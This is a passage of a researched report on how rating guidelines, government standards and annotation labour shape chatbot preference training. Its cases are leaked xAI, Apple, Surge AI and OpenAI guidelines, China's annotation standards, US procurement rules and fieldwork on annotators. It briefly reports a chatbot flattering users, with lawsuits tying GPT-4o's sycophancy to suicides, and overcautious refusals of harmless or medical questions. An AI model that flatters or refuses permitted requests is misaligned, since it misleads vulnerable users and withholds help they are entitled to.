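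xAI had a commercial reason for these rules. Otto Kässi, who has studied annotation at Oxford, thought xAI wanted to distinguish Grok from every other chatbot and that "there seems to be an audience for it". Musk presented the aim as truth-seeking. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, gave *Wired* a third rationale, that models should adapt to their users and lean slightly towards Trump "because he won the popular vote". These aims can conflict. A model that follows the evidence will sometimes contradict what most voters believe, and a model that follows the voters would need to change after an election.

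### Apple's guidelines before and after the inauguration

Apple's case is different because reporters could compare two versions of the same guidelines, one from 2024 and one from March 2025, about two months after Donald Trump returned to office. Politico reported on them in September 2025, using documents from TransPerfect, a translation and data company whose annotators in Barcelona rate answers for Apple. According to AppleInsider, about 200 people there did this work.

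The newer version treated several topics with more caution, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), elections and vaccines (MobileSyrup, 2025). According to iThinkDifferent's *How Trump’s return is reshaping Apple AI guidelines ahead of 2026 launch*, Apple reworded blunt descriptions of intolerance and systemic racism. It also began presenting diversity and equity as controversial, having earlier treated them as essential values. Politico also said Apple had changed its instructions on Trump himself, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*.

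Particle News, an aggregator, gives more detail, though its summary is weaker evidence than the article it condenses. The summary lists Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan among the sensitive topics in the new version and says this version referred to Trump more often. It also names a new category, "Apple Brand Impacts", under which annotators were instructed to treat prompts about Apple, its executives and its reputation as sensitive.

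A company that only labels a topic sensitive leaves annotators unsure which answers to prefer. The label might mean that they should check facts more carefully, favour answers that present several views, or favour refusals, and each of these would train the model differently. For example, checking answers about vaccines against medical evidence would make the model more accurate, while rewarding answers that avoid the subject would make it less useful.

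The reported change on DEI is easier to interpret. An annotator who reads that diversity is a company value will probably prefer an answer that supports it. If the guidelines instead call diversity controversial, the same annotator has a reason to prefer an answer that presents both sides, even if their own view is the same.

Apple and TransPerfect both rejected Politico's account. According to Particle News, Apple told Politico that its work followed its published principles for responsible AI and denied any shift in approach. TransPerfect said it had received more than 70 routine guideline updates over the past year. AppleInsider thought Politico had given ordinary revisions a political meaning, and noted that both companies had denied changing "policy" but neither had denied updating the guidelines. A company can truthfully say that its principles are the same while giving annotators different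 rules for applying them, so the denials don't settle whether Apple removed the passages on racism and reclassified DEI, or why.

The number of updates weakens the argument from timing. If TransPerfect's figure is right, a new revision arrived about every five days, so one would have followed the inauguration no matter who had won the election. Many other revisions came between the two versions that Politico compared, so the comparison cannot show when each change was made, and some changes may date from before the election.

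Frequent updating doesn't explain the direction of the changes. A general wish to avoid trouble with any government would account for the whole list better than a wish to please Trump. Trump had made DEI a target, and Apple had reason to avoid a dispute with his administration, but that would not explain why Kashmir was on the list. Taiwan and Kashmir matter to the governments of China and India, where Apple makes and sells its products.

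### Surge AI's safety rules

Surge AI hires annotators through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, and counts Google and OpenAI among its clients. In July 2025, a reporter found its "Updated Safety Guidance" in a Google Doc that anyone with the link could open. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes the document's rules on medical advice, sexual content, violence, hate speech and other subjects.

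Surge told annotators that most changes in this version "allow the chatbots to do MORE than we allowed them to do before". It also said that if they were marking answers as unsafe that they personally thought were fine, they were probably misreading the rules or "overthinking it". In this passage, Surge used annotators' own judgement as a check only against excessive caution. It did not suggest that an annotator who found a permitted answer dangerous might have spotted a mistake in the rules.

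Some of the rules depended on how a user phrased a question. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?", but if asked how people break into office buildings, it could give a general account of avoiding security and looking for unsecured entrances. It could explain how manufacturers make guns but not how to make one with a 3D printer. Limiting the detail has a clear safety purpose, since a general account is less useful to a burglar. A burglar can easily get around the phrasing rule by asking the second question, although the rule does stop the chatbot from appearing to help with a declared crime.

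Surge applied a similar distinction to jokes and hate speech. It wanted chatbots to refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people were trying to impose a "gay agenda". If a user asked for a good joke about gay people, the chatbot should tell a harmless one, because the user might want inoffensive humour. Surge suggested one about straight and gay French fries. In both cases, annotators had to guess the user's purpose from a single sentence. Thomas le Bonniec, a researcher on digital labour in Paris, told the magazine that this put them in a "murky, gray zone", and that such work challenges the idea that annotators are unskilled.

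The rule for medical questions was stricter. Annotators had to treat medical advice as "always prohibited" and prefer a disclaimer that sent the user to a healthcare professional. Such a rule protects a company from liability for bad advice, but its effect on users is mixed because it also withholds simple advice from people who cannot easily see a doctor.

Surge told annotators that claims about AI taking over the world were "not a dangerous content violation" and should be marked "Unrelated to Safety". The magazine interpreted this as a statement that superintelligent AI was no cause for concern, and le Bonniec saw a "techno-solutionist" outlook in it. But the rule may only be about how to classify sentences in a chat. Someone very worried about AI could have written it, because predicting an AI takeover does not help anyone commit a crime the way bomb instructions do.

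Surge removed the document from public view after the magazine contacted it. A spokesperson said it was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". Surge had last updated it on 16 July 2024, a year before the story appeared, so this version was not several years old, though parts of it may have been. The claim about internal research is harder to check. The instructions were written for data workers and refer to what "we" allow chatbots to do. The article does not connect them to a particular client, so they can't be used to explain why ChatGPT or any other product refuses a question.

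A second Surge document was more clearly connected to a client. *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025) relays a Business Insider report about a spreadsheet specifying which websites Surge's workers should mine when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Unlike a rating rule, such a list limits the material workers draw on before anybody compares two answers.

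### What OpenAI's reviewers mark down

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which covers the most recent leak, reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate ChatGPT's replies. Internal documents describe efforts to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them) and to stop it from presenting itself as human.

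According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a reviewer reads an anonymised excerpt, summarises what the user was trying to do, then criticises several versions of the reply and rates each from one to seven. OpenAI wanted fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language. It also objected to patronising tones and claims of personal experience, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. ChatGPT could say "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

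A small deduction can change which reply wins. Suppose a reviewer would otherwise give a flattering reply a six and a plain one a five, but takes two points off for flattery because of the guidelines. The plain reply then wins five to four. Four replies form six pairs, three of which include the flattering reply. If OpenAI converts the ratings into comparisons, the rule could reverse as many as three results from one conversation.

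Tom's Hardware noted that reviewers flagged obvious mistakes but did not otherwise assess factual accuracy. A modest, well-written reply with a subtle error could therefore outscore a correct one full of emojis. OpenAI presumably checks accuracy elsewhere, and the final model depends on how much weight each source of feedback receives. Training could still reward confident errors if it gave too much weight to ratings from reviewers trained to judge tone.

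One reviewer said the guidelines changed frequently and sometimes contradicted one another. If OpenAI pools ratings from different months without recording which rules applied, the rules become a hidden context of the kind that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe. Annotators could prefer one reply under the March rules and another under the June rules, and the reward model would treat the difference as ordinary disagreement.

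These are some of the clearest instructions in the leaks that benefit users but may hurt the company. People often like flattery, so discouraging it may make the product less appealing. But OpenAI also has a legal interest in the rule. Cox reported that several lawsuits allege that the sycophancy of an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides. The rule protects vulnerable users and gives OpenAI evidence that it responded to the problem.

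OpenAI acknowledged that some personal details can get past its privacy filter. After the story appeared, it pointed to its website, where it explains that humans may review content to "improve model performance", according to IBTimes Australia. Anthropic confirmed that it also improves Claude through human review of conversations from users who have opted in. In their responses, neither company disputed the reported instructions on flattery or human-like claims.

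### The interests behind the instructions

Companies rarely state a motive for each rule, so the table sorts the main reported instructions by who would benefit most directly if annotators followed them.

| Interest | Reported instructions |
|---|---|
| Product differentiation | xAI: mark down "woke" answers and encourage openness to unproven ideas. OpenAI: fewer emojis and less "AI-speak". Surge AI: allow chatbots to answer more questions. |
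| Brand protection | Apple: treat prompts about the company and its executives as sensitive. |
| Legal risk | Surge AI: refuse medical advice. xAI: flag defamation, copyrighted material and sensitive personal data. |
| Political exposure | Apple: treat DEI, elections, vaccines and disputed territories with more caution. |
| User and public safety | OpenAI: mark down flattery and claims of human experience. Surge AI: refuse instructions for break-ins and 3D-printed guns. xAI: flag content that sexualises children. |

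Many rules could go in more than one row. Refusing to defame someone protects both that person and the company, and xAI's stance on "woke" answers presumably appeals to both its owner and its customers. The interests are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. If Surge had cared only about patients' health, it could have allowed low-risk medical advice and required a referral for dangerous symptoms. Its total ban makes more sense if the company's main worry is liability, or if it doubts that annotators can judge which advice is safe.

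Apple's brand category would be the clearest case of a company protecting itself at users' expense if annotators used it to discourage criticism, for example by lowering the rating of accurate reports about Apple's labour practices. They might also have used it to catch false claims about Apple products, such as invented features, which would help users. An example of a preferred answer would show how they used it.

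The same instructions can also be applied to far more answers than human annotators could review. The CBS News explainer describes how developers write detailed manuals of their preferred ethical stances, which human reviewers or AI systems use to evaluate answers. With AI feedback, a model applies the manual to every answer, without the lapses of an annotator who gets bored or ignores a rule. A leaked guideline is little evidence of whether human annotators followed it, but when a model does the labeling, the guideline may describe the training labels much more closely.

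### What developers publish themselves

Some companies publish model specifications, which set out how their models should behave. These documents are evidence of what a company is willing to defend in public, and they have some connection to feedback data. When OpenAI released the first draft of its *Model Spec* in May 2024, the company said it intended researchers and annotators working on RLHF to use the document as guidelines. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and said that Claude uses it to generate training data and rank possible answers.

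OpenAI's public and private instructions agree on flattery. The *Model Spec* tells the model not to be sycophantic, and Project Lily's reviewers mark sycophancy down. This is one of the few points on which outsiders can compare a specification with the instructions annotators received. The agreement suggests that the specification had some practical effect, or at least that both documents came from the same policy. They may still differ on subjects for which the private instructions have not leaked.

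The specifications are also fairly open about company interests. OpenAI's first draft listed reflecting well on OpenAI as an objective, and a February 2025 revision listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a goal. A later version barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's behaviour could cause the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight. It also wants Claude to assess Anthropic's conduct as candidly as anyone else's. An annotator or model following this rule would not prefer an answer just because it made Anthropic look good.

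A specification's general principles can hide political differences between companies. OpenAI wants its model to describe significant views fairly but to be clear when a claim contradicts well-established evidence. xAI has a similar rule against saying both sides have merit when they do not. Two companies could adopt the same rule and still train their models to give opposite answers about diversity quotas if they disagreed about where the evidence is clear. Outsiders would learn more about these differences from a few hundred labelled examples than from more principles.

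In *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Ilias Chalkidis examined public documentation for six families of models from five organisations: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He looked at which values the developers had chosen and what data they had used to instil them. He thought researchers had neglected these subjects in favour of training techniques. His survey was limited to what companies had decided to publish, and it did not include xAI or Apple, whose leaked guidelines contain the most political detail.

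The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models covers whether xAI explains how it uses data from its products in training. xAI's privacy policy allows the company to use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to develop and improve its service. The assessors concluded that this gave some information about the role of usage data but did not directly answer their question.

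These gaps make it hard to say how unusual xAI's or Apple's instructions are. Brent Mittelstadt, who directs research at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Business Insider that little is known about how companies such as OpenAI and Meta train chatbots on polarising issues. He thought xAI was the biggest company actively trying to take a political stance, and said he would be surprised if others told annotators to let a chatbot entertain conspiracy theories. He also thought companies had an incentive to keep chatbots friendly to advertisers, and noted that the chatbots seemed to avoid politics. Guidelines that reward this avoidance would also be a political choice, though one less likely to attract press coverage.

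## What laws and government standards require of feedback data

American companies' rating guidelines became public mostly through leaks. China's government has written industry-wide requirements for annotation, covering who may annotate, who settles disagreements and what a preferred answer may contain. The United States has set conditions on the AI systems that federal agencies buy, while the European Union and California require developers to disclose some facts about their training data. These rules show what a government intends, but not whether annotators comply.

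### China's annotation standard

The most detailed of these documents is the Chinese national standard GB/T 45674-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and China's standards agency issued it jointly in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. A sales listing, *GB/T 45674-2025 English PDF* (2025), classes it as a recommended standard, which means it is not binding by itself. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the 2024 draft into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). In October 2025, CSET had not yet seen a public copy of the final version, but the regulatory news service MLex now hosts one, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025).

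The standard divides annotation into two kinds. Functional annotation teaches a model to carry out tasks, such as describing a city to a tourist, and safety annotation teaches it to respond safely to risky prompts. Both can involve preference annotation, which the standard defines as scoring or ranking several answers to the same prompt.

The definition of annotation includes automated methods, so a developer could not avoid the standard by switching to AI feedback. Any generative AI service that a firm uses to help with labelling must comply with Chinese law on generative AI.

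The Chinese standard requires annotators to take a training course and pass a test before they start work. The test covers the relevant laws, the annotation rules and the ability to recognise what the state considers a risk. Annotators must retake the test periodically and after any major change to the rules, and those who fail lose permission to annotate. By comparison, OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors for agreement with its own researchers.

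One annotator labels each item and a different person reviews it. If several annotators disagree, an arbitrator decides. If the arbitrator rejects the result, the firm must discard the item or send it back for relabelling. This procedure fits Coyne's extension model. It is less suited to finding out what people think, because the training data will contain only the arbitrator's verdict, even if the annotators were evenly split. The reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues designed to detect such disagreements could not detect the split from that data.

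Firms must also log every correction, recording both versions of the label, who made each one and when. These logs help a firm find careless work, but they also let a manager or inspector trace an unwelcome preference to the person who expressed it.

### What a preferred answer may contain

Functional data must not contain any risky content. In safety data, the rejected answer may contain risky content, because annotators need something to reject, but the preferred answer must not.

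Take the earlier example, in which 70 of 100 annotators preferred the answer that criticized a government's handling of a protest. Suppose the government is China's and a reviewer decides that this answer harms the country's image. None of the 70 votes for it can stay in the data. If the critical answer loses every comparison, the Bradley-Terry formula has no finite best fit, because a larger gap always fits the data better. In practice, the developer stops training at some point, which limits the gap. If reviewers miss some cases and the critical answer still wins 5% of the time, the gap is ln(5/95) = −2.9. With a penalty strength of 1, ideal training would then cut the odds of the critical answer to a nineteenth of what they were.

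The standard also recommends minimum amounts of safety data. The 2024 draft called for at least 30% of fine-tuning annotations to concern safety. The final version recommends at least 3%, and at least 200 safety entries for each of 31 types of risk. A firm would need 6,200 entries if each covered one risk. For developers with fewer than about 207,000 entries, that is more than 3% of the dataset, so the second recommendation is stricter. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, and 6,200 entries would be nearly a fifth of a dataset that size.

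SAMR does not explain the reduction from 30% to 3%. The draft listed three drafting organisations, including the national network emergency response centre. The final version lists about forty, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and two police research bodies. Developers had reason to want a lower quota, since safety annotation costs money and too much of it can make a chatbot refuse harmless requests. They may have argued for the change, but the drafters could also have decided on their own that 30% was impractical.

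| Provision | 2024 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended share of safety annotation | At least 30% | At least 3% |
| Recommended entries per type of risk | No figure | At least 200 |
| Safety failures that void a batch | More than 5% | More than 5% |
| Result rejected by the arbitrator | Relabel | Discard or relabel |
| Annotators' test | Rules, tools, risks and data security | The same, plus relevant laws |
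| Annotation platforms | Preferably Chinese-made | No preference |

The 5% limit gives annotation vendors a reason to be cautious. In a batch of 1,000 safety entries, the vendor can correct up to 50 failures, but a 51st voids the batch. The rule for functional data is stricter in one respect. Firms must check a sample from each batch by hand and void the batch if they find any illegal or harmful content. SAMR does not set the sample size. If 1% of a large batch contained such content and a reviewer checked 100 random entries, the chance of finding at least one would be 63%. A vendor that could lose a batch over a single borderline answer will probably discourage annotators from preferring such answers.

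### The risk list and the Beijing example

The list of risks appears in a companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates into English. The list begins with eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values". The first three are inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the national image, and promoting separatism or undermining social stability. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information.

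Most of the remaining 23 risks would be familiar to a lawyer in Europe or America. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven concern harm to individuals, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two cover inaccurate or useless answers in services that need particular care, such as medical information. But under one of these two, an answer is inaccurate if it grossly conflicts with "mainstream perception", and that definition could also rule out unpopular opinions.

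The national-image rule gives annotators the least guidance. The list does not distinguish between a false accusation against the Chinese government and an accurate report that embarrasses it. A firm could interpret the rule narrowly and allow well-sourced criticism, but the penalties for a bad batch encourage a broad interpretation.

Neither version of the annotation standard includes a politically sensitive example. In the example of functional preference annotation, a tourist going to Beijing asks about the city. In both versions, the preferred answer is a long, enthusiastic description of the city's monuments, gardens, opera and business district. The rejected answer in the CSET translation of the draft is also positive, calling Beijing "a vibrant and charming city that's worth a visit", but it is only two sentences long. The drafters did not explain why it was worse. The obvious reason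 is that it gives the tourist almost no information, but an annotator could also conclude that longer answers are better or that praise should be more lavish.

In the SAMR version, the rejected answer describes Beijing as one of China's most important cities, then advises against going there and recommends Nanjing. A note describes this answer as not useful, which is fair because the user has already chosen Beijing and the answer gives no reason to change plans. But the new pair contrasts praise of the capital with advice to avoid it, so an annotator might learn to reject discouraging answers even when they are justified. The pair is weak evidence of political censorship because a tourist's question does not call for criticism of the government.

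The final version also changed the safety examples. It replaced a user who wanted to run a red light safely with one who wants pirated software and another who asks how to build a perpetual motion machine. The preferred answer to the last request explains that the machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, and the rejected answer gives instructions for building one. Most developers in any country would make the same choices. How a firm applies the political part of the list depends on the examples it writes for its own annotators.

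### How a recommended standard gains force

The legal basis for these standards is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which several Chinese ministries issued in July 2023. They are binding on companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Providers must uphold socialist core values, write clear annotation rules, train their annotators and check samples of their work. If regulators inspect a service, the provider must explain its annotation rules. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

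GB/T 45654 turns these duties into checks that an assessor can carry out. According to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation, and the annotation standard gives more detail. GB/T 45654 is only recommended, but a company that ignored it would have to show in some other way that its chatbot was fit for release. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it, so these leading developers know what assessors will look for.

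According to the CSET translation, the assessor reads the annotation rules, looks at records of annotators' training and tests, and examines at least ten sets of documents to confirm that different people labelled and reviewed the data. Every piece of safety data needs a record of human review. The safety rules should cover all 31 risks, but this item is optional in the assessment.

The assessor then tests the model's output with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all the listed risks. The question bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk under socialist core values (such as harm to the national image) and discrimination, but only 20 for each other risk, such as a violation of privacy or copyright.

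The translation defines "model-generated content" as what the model writes before any further processing, so a developer can't pass the 90% test by adding a filter that deletes bad answers. The model itself has to produce acceptable answers, which gives the developer a strong reason to change the preference data. But a good score would not prove that annotators had influenced the answers, because changing preference data is only one of several ways to get acceptable answers.

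In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of one set of questions and no more than 5% of another. The second set must include questions about China's political system, national image, history and revolutionary martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything about Chinese politics. Annotators have to reward refusals of some political questions and approved answers to others, which takes much more judgement than rewarding refusals of them all.

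A third document, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), recommends that developers check annotations and other fine-tuning data for conflicts with "human values or ethics". It also requires developers who use foreign training data to combine it with a reasonable proportion of domestic data in the same batch. The requirement extends to fine-tuning, so a Chinese company that used a public American preference dataset would presumably have to add domestic data. "Foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to a translator's note in CSET's version of GB/T 45654, so Chinese-language preference data from Taiwanese annotators would count as foreign.

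### China's reasons and its critics

The official aims of the Interim Measures, set out in Article 1, are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, protect national security and the public interest, and defend the rights of citizens and organisations (Digital Policy Alert's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). The annotation standard's drafters argue on technical grounds that annotation is decisive for the quality and safety of what a model writes, and that incomplete rules, poor management of annotators and unclear checks introduce new risks.

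This argument has some merit, since separate reviewers, tests and records are sensible in any annotation project. The two rejected answers in the standard's safety examples involve piracy and false science, which have little to do with protecting the government.

CSET objects to what the word "safety" includes. The Chinese term, *anquan*, covers protection from both accidents and deliberate harm. CSET observes that the draft applies it to physical safety and disinformation, but also to censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unfavourably. Both kinds of content are in one list and go through one review, which makes the standard a concrete example of Ball and Hackemann's argument about alignment methods.

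It is less clear how strictly anyone applies the standards. CSET doubts that China can enforce the more demanding parts of GB/T 45654, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A company racing to launch a model might write good documents for the assessor and then rush the annotation. Assessors see records and samples, which would not reveal that an annotator had clicked through comparisons without reading them.

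### Government support for the annotation industry

China also promotes annotation as an industry. In December 2024, its National Data Administration issued a policy on the sector's "high-quality development". *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), a report on the industry's development by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and an AI company of China Telecom, describes annotation as a small starting point for serving a national strategy. It opens with a statement by Xi Jinping that data are a new factor of production, alongside older ones such as land and labour. The report's definition of the industry includes selecting, cleaning and inspecting data as well as labelling them.

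A policy to expand the industry does not determine which answers annotators should prefer, but it gives vendors that hope for public contracts or subsidies another reason to adopt a formally optional standard. The standard is also spreading through private rules. CECC's *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), a draft compliance guide for AI data annotation, lists GB/T 45674 among the documents whose provisions form an essential part of the guide. It covers both annotation firms and the customers who check and accept their work. A developer could make compliance with the guide a condition of payment, which would bind the vendor to the recommended standard by contract.

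### American purchasing rules

The US government influences models as a customer. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that oversees federal spending and purchasing, issued a memorandum to agency heads. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, describes the aim as reliable outputs "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas".

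The order sets out two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology.

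The order does not mention annotators or rating guidelines, but its second principle implicitly covers guidelines that instruct annotators to prefer one side's answers, since these are an obvious way to build in a partisan judgement. On a plain reading, the principle applies to the right as well as the left. xAI's instruction that questions about racism against white people should get "a hard yes" is as much a judgement as the opposite instruction would be. A developer may be able to keep a slanted guideline if it publishes the slant, because the order makes an exception for judgements that users can easily discover.

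The order also lets vendors show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and directs officials to avoid requiring model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. A vendor could therefore disclose a general model specification and keep its detailed rating guidelines private.

The budget office's guidance mainly directs vendors seeking federal contracts to measure political bias in their models and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's December 2025 article *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political*. These measurements are of the models' outputs, so a vendor whose model failed could correct it without changing the preference data.

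Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* advises contractors to read new contract clauses carefully and notes some exemptions, including for models that a contractor uses only incidentally for administrative work. The effect on annotation depends on how agencies word those clauses, since a request for documents on post-training could cover rating guidelines but a request for test results would not. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence* lists the guidance as expiring on 11 December 2027 unless the office's director intervenes.

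The office says the policy will increase public trust. A government department has good reason to want accurate answers from software it pays for, and to want to know whether the software favours a political party. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication *Lawfare*, criticises the guidance as too weak. Vendors can evaluate their own models, so they could choose tests that their models pass, and existing contracts receive little scrutiny.

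The order prohibits partisan bias but names only an ideology associated with the left, so vendors can infer which kind of bias is likely to lose them a contract. A cautious company might then instruct annotators to mark down favourable statements about diversity programmes and pay less attention to bias in the other direction. This would make its model less neutral, even though the order requires neutrality. No published contract or guideline yet shows a company doing this in response to the order.

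### What disclosure laws reveal

The European Union and California require developers to publish information about training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary covers post-training as well as pretraining. A California law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 to generative AI that the public can use. It requires developers to describe their training datasets in general terms, including where the datasets came from, whether the developers bought or licensed them, and the types of labels in any labeled datasets.

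California's rule comes closer to covering preference data, because a record of which answer an annotator preferred is a kind of label. But a developer could probably satisfy it by stating that it had bought human comparisons of chatbot answers from commercial vendors. That statement would not reveal who the annotators were, what their guidelines required or how many of their votes the developer discarded. Apple's reported change to its guidelines on diversity, for example, would not alter the type of label.

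The EU's summary has a similar limit because lawmakers wanted it to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest find out whether developers had used their material. The template therefore concentrates on sources. A newspaper can look for its website in the list of scraped sources, but a user who suspects that annotators marked down criticism of a company would find nothing relevant. Developers can reasonably argue that detailed annotation guidelines are trade secrets, but they could still publish the number of annotators, the countries where they worked and the share of judgements discarded without helping competitors much.

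### Direct rules and strong incentives

The instruments differ in how directly they act on preference data. The table lists them from the most to the least direct.

| Instrument | What it regulates | Effect on preference data | Pressure to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45674 (China) | Annotators, annotation rules and labels | Bars risky content from preferred answers | Recommended, but assessors and customers can rely on it |
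| GB/T 45654 (China) | Annotation records and model outputs | Checks the annotation process and rewards labels that help the model pass | Recommended, but supports the filing of models |
| Order 14319 and its guidance (US) | Models that agencies buy | Indirect, through bias tests and documents | Loss of a federal contract |
| AI Act and AB 2013 (EU and California) | Public descriptions of training data | None on which answer wins | Legal duty to publish |
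| Informal pressure | Nothing in writing | Depends on what the company fears | Possible retaliation or loss of favour |

The rules that address feedback data most directly don't necessarily influence it most. A Chinese developer could depart from the recommended share of safety annotation without much consequence, but could hardly launch a public chatbot that kept failing the output tests. Developers choose how to pass those tests, and may end up with stricter rating guidelines than the annotation standard recommends. In the United States, a company can ignore the purchasing rules if it has few government customers, but not if it depends on federal work.

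Informal pressure is the hardest to study because there is no text to examine. Apple's reported revisions, for example, came at least four months before Trump signed the order, so the order cannot have required them. Critics can quote a written rule, by contrast, and in some countries challenge it in court.

China's published standards don't fully determine how annotators judge text, because each firm still writes its own annotation rules. Regulators can inspect those rules, but the public can't. The standards list harming the national image as a risk, but outsiders can't see the examples that teach annotators whether a paragraph about a factory accident would count.

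## Fieldwork on annotation and the firms that sell it

Rating guidelines and government standards affect a model only if annotators follow them. Researchers who have watched annotators at work found that the annotators usually gave the answer the client wanted, often because they could not afford to do otherwise. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two annotation vendors, one in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers and one in Sofia that relied on about 60 freelancers. They interviewed 24 people, including annotators, managers at vendors in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin company that trains models on labelled images.

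Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, combined material from the Buenos Aires vendor, which they call Alamo, with a study of three online platforms operating in Venezuela. They conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients, analysed 210 instruction documents, and signed up to the platforms to do some tasks themselves. The two studies share several informants, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

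### Learning the client's answer

Managers and annotators at both vendors defined quality as doing what the client expected. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said she had been certain of her interpretation on one project until the client corrected it, and then concluded that she had been wrong all along. An engineer at a German company that buys labels defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines."

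This habit persisted even when the client had no answer in mind. One prospective client asked the Buenos Aires team to invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. The annotators worried that they didn't know what the client expected, and the quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most.

Workers deferred to clients on social judgements as well as on trivial ones, such as whether a pick-up counts as a car. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech on one of the Venezuelan platforms, said that the client would not regard a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino reader would. He expected his work to be marked wrong if he disagreed. In another task, the client instructed workers not to count as racist an image that Miceli and Posada considered clearly antisemitic.

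Most annotators did not feel that anyone was imposing a view on them. In Sofia, a worker called Ali managed a project that sorted photographed faces by sex, age and ethnicity. He found it easy, because the client's email contained all he needed. Miceli and colleagues argue that workers had stopped noticing that someone had chosen the categories. A simpler explanation is that many labels were obvious. Interviews can't easily distinguish these explanations, because an annotator who has absorbed the client's view gives the same answer as one who agreed with it from the start.

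### Pay and confidentiality

The contract gives vendors a reason to discourage disagreement. Alamo recorded every change clients made to their instructions so that, if a client complained, it could prove it had labelled the data as instructed. Annotators' concerns had to pass through several layers of managers and rarely reached the client. Alamo's workers had won a fixed salary by organising, but they had less success in questioning the labels.

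Platform workers were even less able to object. They earned about $20 a week on average, when the Venezuelan minimum wage was, by workers' estimates, about $1 a month. The platforms paid workers only once they had earned a minimum of between $5 and $12, and workers banned before then lost the money. One worker, Juan, lost his account without explanation and said that asking about it in the platform's chat channel could also lead to a ban. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that platform data work was the main source of income for three-quarters of the Venezuelan workers in its study.

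Alamo paid the Argentine minimum wage, $1.70 an hour in 2019, and recruited from slums as part of its social mission. A project manager said the company preferred not to hire candidates who seemed able to find work elsewhere. Many of its annotators were proud of having a desk job and said it was better than any work they had done before. This hiring policy helped people whom other employers rejected, but it also gave Alamo workers for whom arguing with a client was risky.

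In its instructions, one client assured annotators that "we value your individual opinion", then warned that anyone who gave low-quality responses would lose both access and pay. Annotators had no way to know whether the client would count an unusual opinion as low-quality.

Confidentiality also made it harder for workers to object. Platform workers signed contracts and non-disclosure agreements in English, which many of them could not fully read. When a client wanted pictures of identity documents to train a system for detecting fakes, Alamo's managers had to reassure uneasy workers without revealing much about the client's purpose. Annotators can hardly argue that a label is wrong if they don't know what it is for. Alamo also required the researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they cannot name the clients, and outsiders cannot trace the practices the researchers saw to a particular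 product.

### How scoring removes dissent

The three Venezuelan platforms scored workers automatically, and every platform worker Miceli and Posada interviewed reported being banned from tasks because of low scores. The platforms gave workers the same item twice to see whether their answers matched, and compared answers with labels prepared in advance. The researchers concluded from the interviews and earlier observations of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, that the platforms also compared each worker's answers with those of the majority.

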